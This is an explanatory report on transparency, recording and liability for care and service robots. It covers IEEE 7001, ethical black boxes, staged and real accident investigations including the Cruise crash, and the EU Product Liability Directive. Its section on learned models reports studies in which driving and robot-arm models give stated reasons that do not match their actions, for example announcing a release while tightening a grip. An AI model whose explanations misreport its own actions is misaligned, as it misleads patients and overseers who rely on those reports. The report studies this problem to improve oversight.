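A company can also use the standard before it builds anything. In the worked example, nextVac, a fictional maker of household vacuum cleaners, wants to sell a cleaning robot to hospitals and care homes. Its team visits such places and talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. The team then writes a transparency specification, drafts a product specification from it, and assesses that draft for ethical risks under BS 8611. It repeats the process until the design is feasible and deals with the risks.

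For users, nextVac chooses levels 1 (a manual) and 2 (an interactive online guide). It omits both question functions because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. For the public, it also chooses levels 1 and 2. The robot must look like a machine, show where its sensors are, and come with published information about what it stores, and it may not store personal data.

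Certifiers get level 3, which adds a simulation of the robot to the safety documents. Lawyers get level 4, which includes complete audit trails of the company's quality and ethics procedures. Accident investigators get level 3, which is a log that includes high-level decisions. The company leaves out visualisation tools and the reasons for those decisions because the robot does few things and does not learn.

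Writing down why a level is unnecessary lets other people challenge the reasoning. If nextVac later installed a navigation system that learns, its argument for omitting the robot's reasons would no longer hold. Level 3 for investigators, however, calls for a log in an existing standard format, and Winfield and colleagues note that no such format existed for robots in general. In 2021 a real nextVac would have had to adapt a format used for cars or settle for level 2.

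The care robot would need more transparency features than the cleaning robot. It talks to patients and decides when to offer or withdraw a drink, so its maker would struggle to justify leaving out the "why" function or the log of reasons.

### Explanations read from a plan

A robot is easiest to explain when its software contains an explicit plan. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, used a small tracked robot called R5 that searches an area for people. Its plan has six "drives", each with a priority and a condition that activates it. R5 roams by default. When its corner sensors detect a nearby obstacle, a higher-priority drive makes it reverse and turn. The sleep drive, which saves the battery, grows stronger over time but takes effect only near an obstacle, so that R5 does not become a trip hazard in the middle of the floor.

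The planner reports each part of the plan as it starts, succeeds or fails. A "why" function can therefore look up the active drive and the condition that triggered it, and produce a sentence such as "R5 reversed because its sensors detected an obstacle." A "what if" function could apply the same conditions to hypothetical sensor readings. It could answer a patient's question about falling only if someone had already defined a fall in terms of those readings. The explanations are also only as accurate as the robot's perception. If a reflection caused a false detection, R5 would report an obstacle that wasn't there, though it would still correctly identify why it reversed.

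Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) argue in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* that a robot's ordinary decisions, as well as its failures, should be open to inspection at any time. A user should be able to ask about the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability, and about anything unexpected. A plan like R5's may call its elements thousands of times a minute, too often for anyone to follow each call. Their display software, ABOD3, draws the plan as a diagram in which elements flash when the robot uses them, glow more with repeated use and then fade. Visitors see only the top level of the diagram, but developers can open every branch to find a fault.

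People also value seeing a robot's plan for household tasks. In *SHRIMP* (2026), participants directed a robot that set a table, prepared a snack and cleaned up. They rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit its steps than when it showed no plan (p = 0.026, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce). Nineteen participants said seeing the steps helped them understand the plan. Some used the steps to work out where their instructions had gone wrong.

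### What onlookers learn from a live display

People who rate a robot as transparent do not necessarily understand it correctly. Wortham and colleagues tested this with two groups who had no training on R5. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5, and 23 of them also saw the ABOD3 display. In the second, 55 adults watched R5 itself at a science centre in Bristol, where the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others.

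Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person with it was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which group it came from.

| | Without display | With display | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video: mean accuracy | 1.86 | 3.39 | 0.0065 |
| Live robot: mean accuracy | 1.89 | 3.52 | 0.0013 |

The two rows are not strictly comparable. Both scores are on a scale labelled 0 to 6, but the second experiment also counted a question about why the robot stopped, which the first had dropped as ambiguous. Within each experiment the display improved understanding considerably, but the average viewer of the video still earned little more than half the available points. Even some science and engineering graduates remained badly mistaken, including one who thought R5 might be mapping the area to throw something into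 a bucket.

In the video experiment, 65% of people who saw the display said the robot was thinking, compared with 36% of those who didn't. The researchers had expected the opposite. The difference was not significant with the live robot, but the video result suggests that showing people a robot's workings may not make it seem more like a machine.

A visual display is little use to a patient who cannot see it. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its active behaviours aloud and found that this improved understanding about as much as the visual display did. *Why robots should be technical* (2020) found that a visualisation of the robot's state sometimes confused users and left them unable to explain its errors. An instruction video made the display less confusing and improved people's knowledge of the hardware the robot was using, but not of its software.

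### Explanations generated by a learned model

Many newer robots have no plan to read back. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, may write a few sentences of reasoning before it acts. Those sentences may not work as a "why" function, because the network learned to produce them just as it learned to produce the movements, and it could give a plausible reason that played no part in the action.

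*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot actually chose its action. Better driving therefore does not prove that the stated reasons are true.

One way to check faithfulness is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes too. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models. They kept the camera images the same, edited the model's own text and measured how far its planned path moved. Since any change of wording might disturb a network, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

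effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase

One study measured the effect of editing a model's text as a percentage of the effect of blanking out its cameras. In two models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an average effect of 15.65%. Edits that changed the meaning, for example from stopping to driving on, had an effect of only 3.26%. These models depended more on having some text than on what it said. A third model, Alpamayo-1.5, responded more to meaning, with effects of 14% to 19%.

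The team also checked whether unedited statements matched the planned path. When AutoVLA's text mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, it did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. Some of that gap may come from the type of manoeuvre, since a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up further right on a bend. A match also doesn't show that the statement shaped the path, since AutoVLA's statements usually predicted its direction, yet most changes to their meaning barely affected the path.

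Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, obtained a better result from Alpamayo 1.5 by training a second model to detect when its reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards a correct version. On 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. In one example, the model had planned to accelerate because of a green light that applied to another lane. With corrected reasoning, it slowed for the yellow arrow in its own lane. This is compatible with Manalu and colleagues' finding, because text can influence a model's braking even while its statements about left and right remain unreliable.

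The same method failed on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm. Its reasoning became more accurate, but its success rate hardly changed. When the original model generated a plan to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in the next short burst of action 9.0% of the time. It moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and did not move detectably 76.1% of the time. Some of the still grippers may already have been in the right position. The opposite movements are harder to explain. After a plan to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. A care robot with this fault could tell a patient it was releasing a cup while tightening its grip.

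Other tests also suggest that a driving model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it chooses its path. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) slightly altered the written record of a car's recent motion, and the planned path veered off dangerously while the stated reasoning stayed correct. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that hiding an object changed models' decisions about equally often whether or not the object mattered, whereas people changed their decisions only when it did. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions about causes in traffic scenes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and across models, accuracy on these questions had no statistical relationship with the accuracy of the planned paths.

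Training can narrow the gap. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for keeping its scene description, justification, chosen manoeuvre and path consistent with one another. The share of fully consistent outputs rose from 27.7% to 61.4%, though the paths were slightly less accurate than with training for accuracy alone. But when the team added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, the model gave an appropriate reason and a matching response in only 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They also point out that a model can be perfectly consistent and still compute its action without using the text.

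A robot's explanation can instead serve as a commitment against which its actions are checked. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm's model wrote a plan and proposed several sequences of movements. The system simulated each sequence, and a second model picked the one whose outcome best matched the plan. This raised the success rate on familiar tasks by 8%. The method does not reveal why the network proposed those movements, but a patient mainly needs to know that the robot will put the cup down if it has said it will.

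These results expose a weakness in a yes-or-no test. An assessor can press the "why" button, receive a fluent sentence and tick level 3, although the standard's definition of transparency requires honesty. For learned models, the assessor would also need tests like those of Manalu and colleagues, and an agreed threshold for how closely the stated reason must match the action. The standard's drafters saw part of this problem and disagreed about whether a robot should interpret its own behaviour at all, since an interpretation can introduce errors that a plain log would not.

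### Whether more transparency is better

Explanations can make people trust a robot too much. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it. Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, add that simplifying an explanation for lay users can cause misplaced confidence. Too little information is also dangerous. Theodorou and colleagues describe patients who refuse a healthcare robot because they distrust it, and others who keep relying on one without realising that it has failed. They therefore want robots to report their reliability as well as their goals. For example, if a care robot reports that it often misses quiet refusals, a nurse has a reason to stay nearby.

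Privacy also limits how transparent a robot should be. If a visitor asks why the robot keeps offering a patient water, an honest answer might disclose that the patient is dehydrated. The drafters would let an ethical risk assessment determine how much transparency each group should get. They also note that the medium matters. For example, a robot could send the nurse a private message when speaking aloud would reveal too much.

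Experts disagree about how transparency affects security. Farooq and Iqbal warn that attackers could use detailed explanations to manipulate a robot. Theodorou and colleagues argue that secrecy is poor protection and that a visible record of goals and actions helps people trace an attack. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge the tension and recommend tying transparency assessments to existing information-security standards. A manufacturer can disclose that it encrypts patient data, for instance, without publishing the keys. The separate scales also help, because a certifier can examine source code that the public never sees.

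How much computing time an explanation takes depends on where it comes from. R5 runs on a cheap, low-power processor and still reports its plan over Wi-Fi as it moves. By contrast, the steering method of Karnik and colleagues added about 81% to the time Alpamayo 1.5 took to respond. A robot can avoid waiting by generating its reasoning in parallel with its movements, but *Fast ECoT* (2025) found that this generally made the reasoning less faithful, probably because the text lagged behind the action. The drafters acknowledge that the standard gives no detailed advice on implementing the features it describes, so designers have to find their own ways to limit the delay and the loss of faithfulness. The "why" function concerns an action already taken, so a robot with a good log could work out the answer afterwards, outside the control loop.

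People can check what a network does even when nobody can explain its internal workings. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, propose translating a value into explicit limits on a system's inputs and outputs, then monitoring whether the system stays within them. For example, a monitor could check that a robot withdraws a refused cup within one second, without any explanation of the network's behaviour. However, this check would not show a patient why the robot acted as it did.

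### How far the standard has spread

IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* announced the published standard, which three IEEE societies for vehicles, transport and robotics co-sponsored. The standards association also runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme that covers transparency. The announcement gives no figure for the number of products assessed.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes IEEE 7001 in a framework for judging such systems, and the survey *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists it in its references. Neither paper shows that a manufacturer has used the standard on a robot for sale. Winfield and colleagues proposed two signs of the standard's success: assessments of real systems, and more precise versions for fields such as healthcare or driverless cars. Their own published examples, a teddy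 bear and a vacuum cleaner, were hypothetical.

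## Accountability: recording, investigating and assigning responsibility

When a robot injures someone, that person may be unconscious, confused or otherwise unable to say what the machine did, so an investigator needs a record that the robot made at the time. Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) proposed an equivalent for robots that interact with people and published a draft open standard for it. They call it ethical because they consider it irresponsible to deploy such robots without one.

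### What the ethical black box stores

An ethical black box stores a robot's sensor data, actions and decisions, with the date and time of each. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot change how the robot behaves. But if the robot reads the recorder to answer "why did you just do that?", the recorder is no longer passive, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge. A designer could keep it passive by giving the explanation software a second copy of the log.

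The draft standard defines three types of record:

- One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the recorder, and gives the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot.
- One "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- Many "robot data" records hold the operational data, such as motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, spoken commands and the robot's replies.

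When the storage is full, each new robot data record overwrites the oldest one. The responsible person's details are compulsory, which puts into practice the EPSRC principle that people should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot.

A robot data record can also include a decision, stored as a four-digit code, and the reason for it in words. A robot must record the reason to reach level 4 of the IEEE 7001 scale for investigators. However, the whole field is optional, and a manufacturer that uses it may leave the reason blank. The draft also lets each manufacturer choose its own decision codes, so an investigator would need the manufacturer's list to read them.

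Every record ends with a checksum, a number computed from the record's contents. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against tampering, because someone who alters a record can compute a matching checksum. Investigators would also need to know who had access to the recorder after the accident.

### How much data a recorder must hold

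Recording everything a robot does quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a humanoid care robot has 40 joints, and its recorder stores the position the software demanded and the position the joint actually reached. In the draft format, each value takes 16 characters: a four-character label and 12 characters of data. If the recorder keeps up with a control loop that runs 1,000 times a second, the load is:

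40 joints × 2 values × 16 characters × 1,000 = 1,280,000 characters a second

At one byte per character, this comes to 1.28 megabytes a second, or about 4.6 gigabytes an hour, before the recorder adds time stamps or video. A camera image in one of the draft's examples is 307,200 bytes long. Storing 30 of these images a second would add at least 9.2 megabytes a second, about seven times as much as the joint data.

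The default rates proposed in the draft are far lower. The recorder would store motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds, and commands whenever they occurred. Logging the 40 joints once a second would cut the load a thousandfold, to about 4.6 megabytes an hour, but the recorder would often miss fast events. If a patient pushed the cup away for a tenth of a second, the recorder would have about a one-in-ten chance of catching the push.

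Vehicle recorders deal with this problem by keeping data for a shorter time. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, a car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds, compared with 17 to 25 hours for a typical flight recorder. Thirty seconds of the robot's joint data at the full rate would take up only 38 megabytes. A robot could therefore keep a low-rate log of the whole day and save a full-rate log after a collision or an emergency stop. But if the robot does not detect that it has hurt someone, it may never save the full-rate log.

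Overwriting can also conflict with the Machinery Regulation, which requires certain learned safety systems to keep data on their safety decisions for a year. A robot with a small recorder would have to copy those entries elsewhere before overwriting them.

### From a log to an explanation

Accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. *Robot Accident Investigation* recommends why-because analysis for the second question. Investigators list the relevant events, including things that should have happened but did not, and draw a graph of their causes. They check each link by asking whether the later event would still have occurred without the earlier one.

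The paper applies the method to a fictional case in which a woman called Rose falls in her kitchen while her care robot wanders about without raising the alarm. The graph shows that Rose fell because she climbed on a chair to reach a high cupboard, not because of the robot. The robot failed to raise the alarm for several reasons. It was too far away to hear her, repeated disinfecting had almost certainly damaged its sensors, and it had lost its connection to the hub that linked it to the other sensors in her home. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it used the same hub and would have failed anyway.

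The log showed that the robot had detected the lost connection and asked Rose for help, but she probably did not understand the request. The investigators recommend adding a backup connection over the mobile network and sending fault messages to an engineer. If they had looked no further than Rose's forgotten bracelet, they would have missed the fault that could make every alarm in the flat fail.

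Aviation investigators look for lessons and leave others to assign blame. The information they collect in a major investigation may be used only to improve safety, so that staff can speak openly without fear of punishment. But accountability also requires someone to answer for the harm, and a robot's log may be the best evidence both for learning how to improve safety and for deciding who is responsible. If technicians expect their hospital to use the log to discipline them, they may be less willing to explain what it leaves out.

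### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested a recorder and an investigation together in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. In February 2024, volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory acted out an accident with a real exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. Two investigators who had not seen the script then inspected the scene, interviewed the participants and read the recorder's log.

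In the script, a warehouse worker called Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes while his colleague Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him with the machine's added strength, which Paul denies. Paul ignores advice to take a break and goes back to work without waiting for a new supervisor. A box then falls on his face and knocks him unconscious. He later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from raising his hands. His manager thinks Paul was upset after the fight and made a wrong movement.

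The recorder was designed to log 12 values once a second. Four came from muscle sensors on the arms and two were the signals that activated the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, a fault kept the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data.

The investigators were highly confident that the exoskeleton had lost power before the box fell, because every value in the log dropped to zero. They were right, as the organisers had planned the power cut. They had low confidence in their account of the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement during it, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but without the muscle data they could not be sure. The slow logging rate also weakens this evidence, since a shove can begin and end between two samples.

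They recommended that co-workers keep a minimum distance from the exoskeleton's wearer, and that a senior manager's instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor be mandatory. They also recommended a fail-safe to prevent the exoskeleton from freezing under load when the power fails, and a warning to the wearer if the muscle sensors stop working.

A row of zeros in the log could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed, so the investigators wanted a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot was switched on and working. They also found the data hard to interpret and asked for a tool to plot or replay it. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

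This was a single trial, and no second team investigated the same accident without the log, so it cannot show how much the recorder improved the findings. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, also co-wrote *Robot Accident Investigation*, and a team new to its methods might have done less well. Still, the log supported Paul's account over his manager's more convenient explanation.

### The Cruise collision and its disclosure

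A real accident had already shown that a company can have a detailed record and still fail to tell others what it contains. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. According to the 2024 *Consent Order* between Cruise and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a human driver had struck her first, knocked her into the car's path and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

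Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane; immediate braking would have avoided contact |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
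| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. A log with one sample a second would probably have missed the stop, which was the evidence that the car had begun a separate manoeuvre. A log of speed alone could show that the car moved again, but not that the software had mistaken a person under the car for a side impact.

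Cruise's software had also followed its design, which was to move the car out of traffic after a collision and reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff, and that no car should move after a crash until the position of everyone nearby is known.

By the next morning, Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company handled the video, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified staff only at 6:28 a.m., after it had processed the rest of the car's data. An engineer had told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees knew of it before the company met regulators and city officials that day.

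Cruise's representatives decided to let the "video speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging in most of these meetings. In three of them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and fully. NHTSA received its own copy the same day, but Cruise left the dragging out of the written reports it filed one day and nine days after the crash. Cruise first described it in a report to NHTSA a month after the crash.

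California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report regularly on its software updates, known traffic violations and safety measures. Two months later, it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution on a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for the charge.

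Quinn Emanuel had reached a milder conclusion in January 2024. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but did not interview the regulators. An investigation of this kind can uncover a great deal, but the company that commissions it decides what to ask. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

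Cruise's records were less complete than the car's. Quinn Emanuel could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown to the Department of Motor Vehicles, or which employees had looked at particular photographs of the scene. Koopman found no sign of a methodical plan to preserve evidence such as communication logs and the car's software configuration. To investigate its robots properly, a hospital would likewise need to record who received an alarm, who opened the log and what they told the patient's family.

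### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Even a complete account of an accident may not settle who should be held responsible for it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called one version of this problem the responsibility gap. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can understand and control what it does. A machine that learns during use may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Its makers and operators then lack the control that would justify blaming them, and the machine cannot be held responsible either.

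A common reply is that people still make the choices that create the risk. A manufacturer may be unable to predict everything a robot will learn, but it can foresee that some of it will be wrong. It decides whether the robot keeps learning after sale, how hard its arm may push and what happens when the software's confidence is low. In the Cruise crash, a learned model helped predict the pedestrian's movements, but people had decided that the car could move after a collision without human approval. They controlled that decision, even if they had not foreseen this crash.

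In practice, blame often falls on someone with little control. Elish (2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *With Clear Intention* describes her example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after which attention centred on the safety driver's responsibility. It also recounts how people blamed the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant for its partial meltdown in 1979. Likewise, in the 1980s an expert presented computer-controlled airliners as safe even when pilots made mistakes, while US rules still made the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight.

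Suppose a hospital names a nurse as the supervisor of six care robots, and one of them bumps into a patient and starts moving again a twentieth of a second later. She could not have reacted in time even if she had been watching, but the hospital could still hold her responsible because a form lists her as the supervisor.

Elish's examples do not show that operators are always blameless. The investigators found that Paul had broken his company's safety rules. They also recommended changes to the exoskeleton, because a worker who had followed every rule could still have been trapped when the power failed.

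One way to close the gap is to assign responsibility when designing the robot. The recorder can store the name of a responsible person, but that person also needs the information, authority and time to influence what the robot does, which is part of what philosophers mean by meaningful human control. For example, a manufacturer could make a nurse responsible for whether the robot offers drinks, and remain responsible itself for how the arm behaves on contact.

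*With Clear Intention* considers the more radical option of making robots themselves subject to rules and responsibilities. It argues that anything capable of learning must have intentions and consciousness, so a robot that truly learned should have a standing similar to a person's. This argument depends on a demanding definition of learning. Engineers say that a network learns when training adjusts its numbers to reduce errors, which does not obviously require consciousness. Holding the robot responsible would also do little for an injured patient, since the robot has no money to pay compensation.

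Another solution is to separate compensation from blame in law. A court can require a manufacturer to pay for an injury without deciding that anyone there behaved badly.

### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered, but she need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

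The Directive defines software as a product, so the company that supplied a robot's faulty navigation program can be liable along with the company that built the robot. The rules do not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A court judging whether a robot was defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

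If a care robot spills hot tea on a patient, she can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's log, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could save the patient from decoding thousands of joint positions.

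She may also benefit from several presumptions, each of which the manufacturer can try to rebut:

| What has been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer did not disclose the evidence it had to | The robot was defective |
| The robot broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | The robot was defective |
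| The robot was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last of these presumptions matters most for robots that run on neural networks. A patient could hardly show which part of a network made the arm tilt the cup. She would still have to show that a defect was likely, and a log could help her.

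The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has, so a manufacturer that records little has little to hand over. This could discourage it from fitting a detailed recorder. The presumption for technically difficult cases reduces the advantage of recording little, and a company without a log would also struggle to prove that its robot had worked properly. The patient has three years to start a claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. But a recorder that overwrites its oldest entries may lose the evidence within days, and even the Machinery Regulation's one-year storage period could end before she sues, so someone has to copy the log soon after the accident.

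If a defective robot and a careless third party both contribute to an injury, the Directive does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Under such a rule, Cruise could not have reduced its liability for a defective car by pointing to the driver who hit the pedestrian first. A court may, however, reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and this pedestrian had crossed against a signal.

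Part of the responsibility gap remains because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. If the manufacturer keeps updating the software, the relevant period lasts as long as the product stays under the manufacturer's control. A company might use this defence for an unexpected behaviour that a robot learned on the ward. But the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the company itself did not look for it.

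### Claims the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with some damage to property and data. Many of the ethical harms in BS 8611 fall outside it. A patient deceived or embarrassed by a robot could claim under the Directive only if she also suffered one of the kinds of damage it covers, such as a recognised psychological injury.

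The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. Socialist and Green members want AI companies held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act sets duties for companies and lets authorities enforce them, but this is different from compensating an injured person.

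The Product Liability Directive covers software, so it already meets part of the Socialist and Green demand. The dispute matters more for harm that occurs before a product goes on sale. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who is responsible when AI systems cause harm during testing, and one Green member wants a new law to cover testing and development. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A patient hurt by a prototype during a hospital trial might therefore have to rely on national law.

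National law also governs most claims against the people who use robots. If a hospital raises a robot arm's collision threshold against the manufacturer's advice and the arm then bruises a patient, the arm may not have been defective when it was sold. The patient would probably have to sue the hospital and, in many countries, prove that its staff were careless.

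## Human-centred design and human control

Human-centred design makes observing users a routine part of development. For example, a design team that watches patients take cups from a robot arm can discover, before the robot goes on sale, that an ordinary grip triggers its collision detection.

### From a ward visit to a tested design

The team first studies the people and the setting. On a ward, it would watch how nurses hand over drinks, note which patients cannot grip a cup, and find out what changes at night. It turns these observations into requirements and builds a prototype, which may be just a robot arm that a hidden person controls. Patients and nurses try the prototype, and the team revises the design or the requirements and tests again.

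The results of user testing depend on who takes part. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), robots made deliberate errors while bathing younger adults or feeding older ones. The older adults, who had no experience with robots, were more likely to judge the robot on cost, ethics, acceptability and similar concerns than on how well it did the task. The groups used different robots, so age may not explain the difference, but a team that tests only with students could miss such concerns.

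The team's choice of measures also matters. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) evaluated a humanoid's control software and argue that the usual measure, task completion, overlooks how people think and interact. For example, a robot could deliver every cup but move so abruptly that patients flinch.

Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, propose involving stakeholders before there is anything to test. The developer first presents the concept to a group that might include community representatives, lawyers and regulators, and the group may reject it. If the group approves, the designers write the requirements with its help, and a team of designers and group members assesses the ethical risks. The paper is about robot swarms, but a hospital could use the same procedure.

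In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-Assisted Feeding System for Out-of-Lab Use*, Nanavati and colleagues (2025) developed a feeding robot with "community researchers", people with motor impairments who worked as part of the team. Because many things can go wrong during a meal outside a laboratory, the team built an interface that let users customise the robot's behaviour and step in when necessary, rather than trying to make the robot handle every problem by itself. Five users and one community researcher then used the robot to feed themselves meals in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. A community researcher also used it for ten meals at home over five days. The team concluded that user control helped people overcome unexpected problems. However, the study was small and did not compare the robot with one designed without users.

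### Designing for values and for care

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s, adds ethical questions to this procedure. The design team works out whom the robot will affect and which values are at stake, studies what those people care about, and examines how technical features help or harm those values. It also considers people who never use the robot, such as a patient in the next bed whose conversations its microphone picks up. IEEE 7000 describes a similar process for turning values into requirements.

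Designers disagree about where the values should come from. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, explain that published lists give a team a starting point but can neglect values particular to a place or culture. Interviews and observation can reveal those values, but critics object that what people value is not always what they should value. For instance, night staff might welcome a camera that spares them their rounds, while patients lose privacy and company. Reinmund and colleagues recommend using both sources.

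In 2013 the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted value-sensitive design to care robots. She starts with a specific care practice, such as lifting or feeding, and examines how a robot would change four elements of good care, which she takes from the political theorist Joan Tronto. These are attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the person reacts. Van Wynsberghe compares a robot that lifts a patient by itself with an exoskeleton that a nurse wears to lift the patient. Both protect the nurse's back, but the exoskeleton keeps the nurse in contact with the patient.

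The same analysis could change which tasks a hospital gives its care robot. Bringing a drink gives a nurse a chance to notice that a patient is confused or short of breath. A team might therefore have the robot carry water to the ward and the nurse hand it to the patient.

### Tracking and tracing

Even a carefully designed robot needs someone to control it in use. The term "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted people to remain responsible even when nobody directed each action. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. Calvert (2025) applies these conditions to autonomous systems in general in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*.

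The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to relevant human reasons and intentions. A robot that withdraws a cup when the patient turns away meets this condition in that case, even though nobody has pressed a button. If it keeps offering the cup, it fails the condition, even if a nurse holds an emergency stop. Reasons can conflict, as when a patient refuses water and the hospital wants to prevent dehydration, so someone must decide in advance which reason should prevail.

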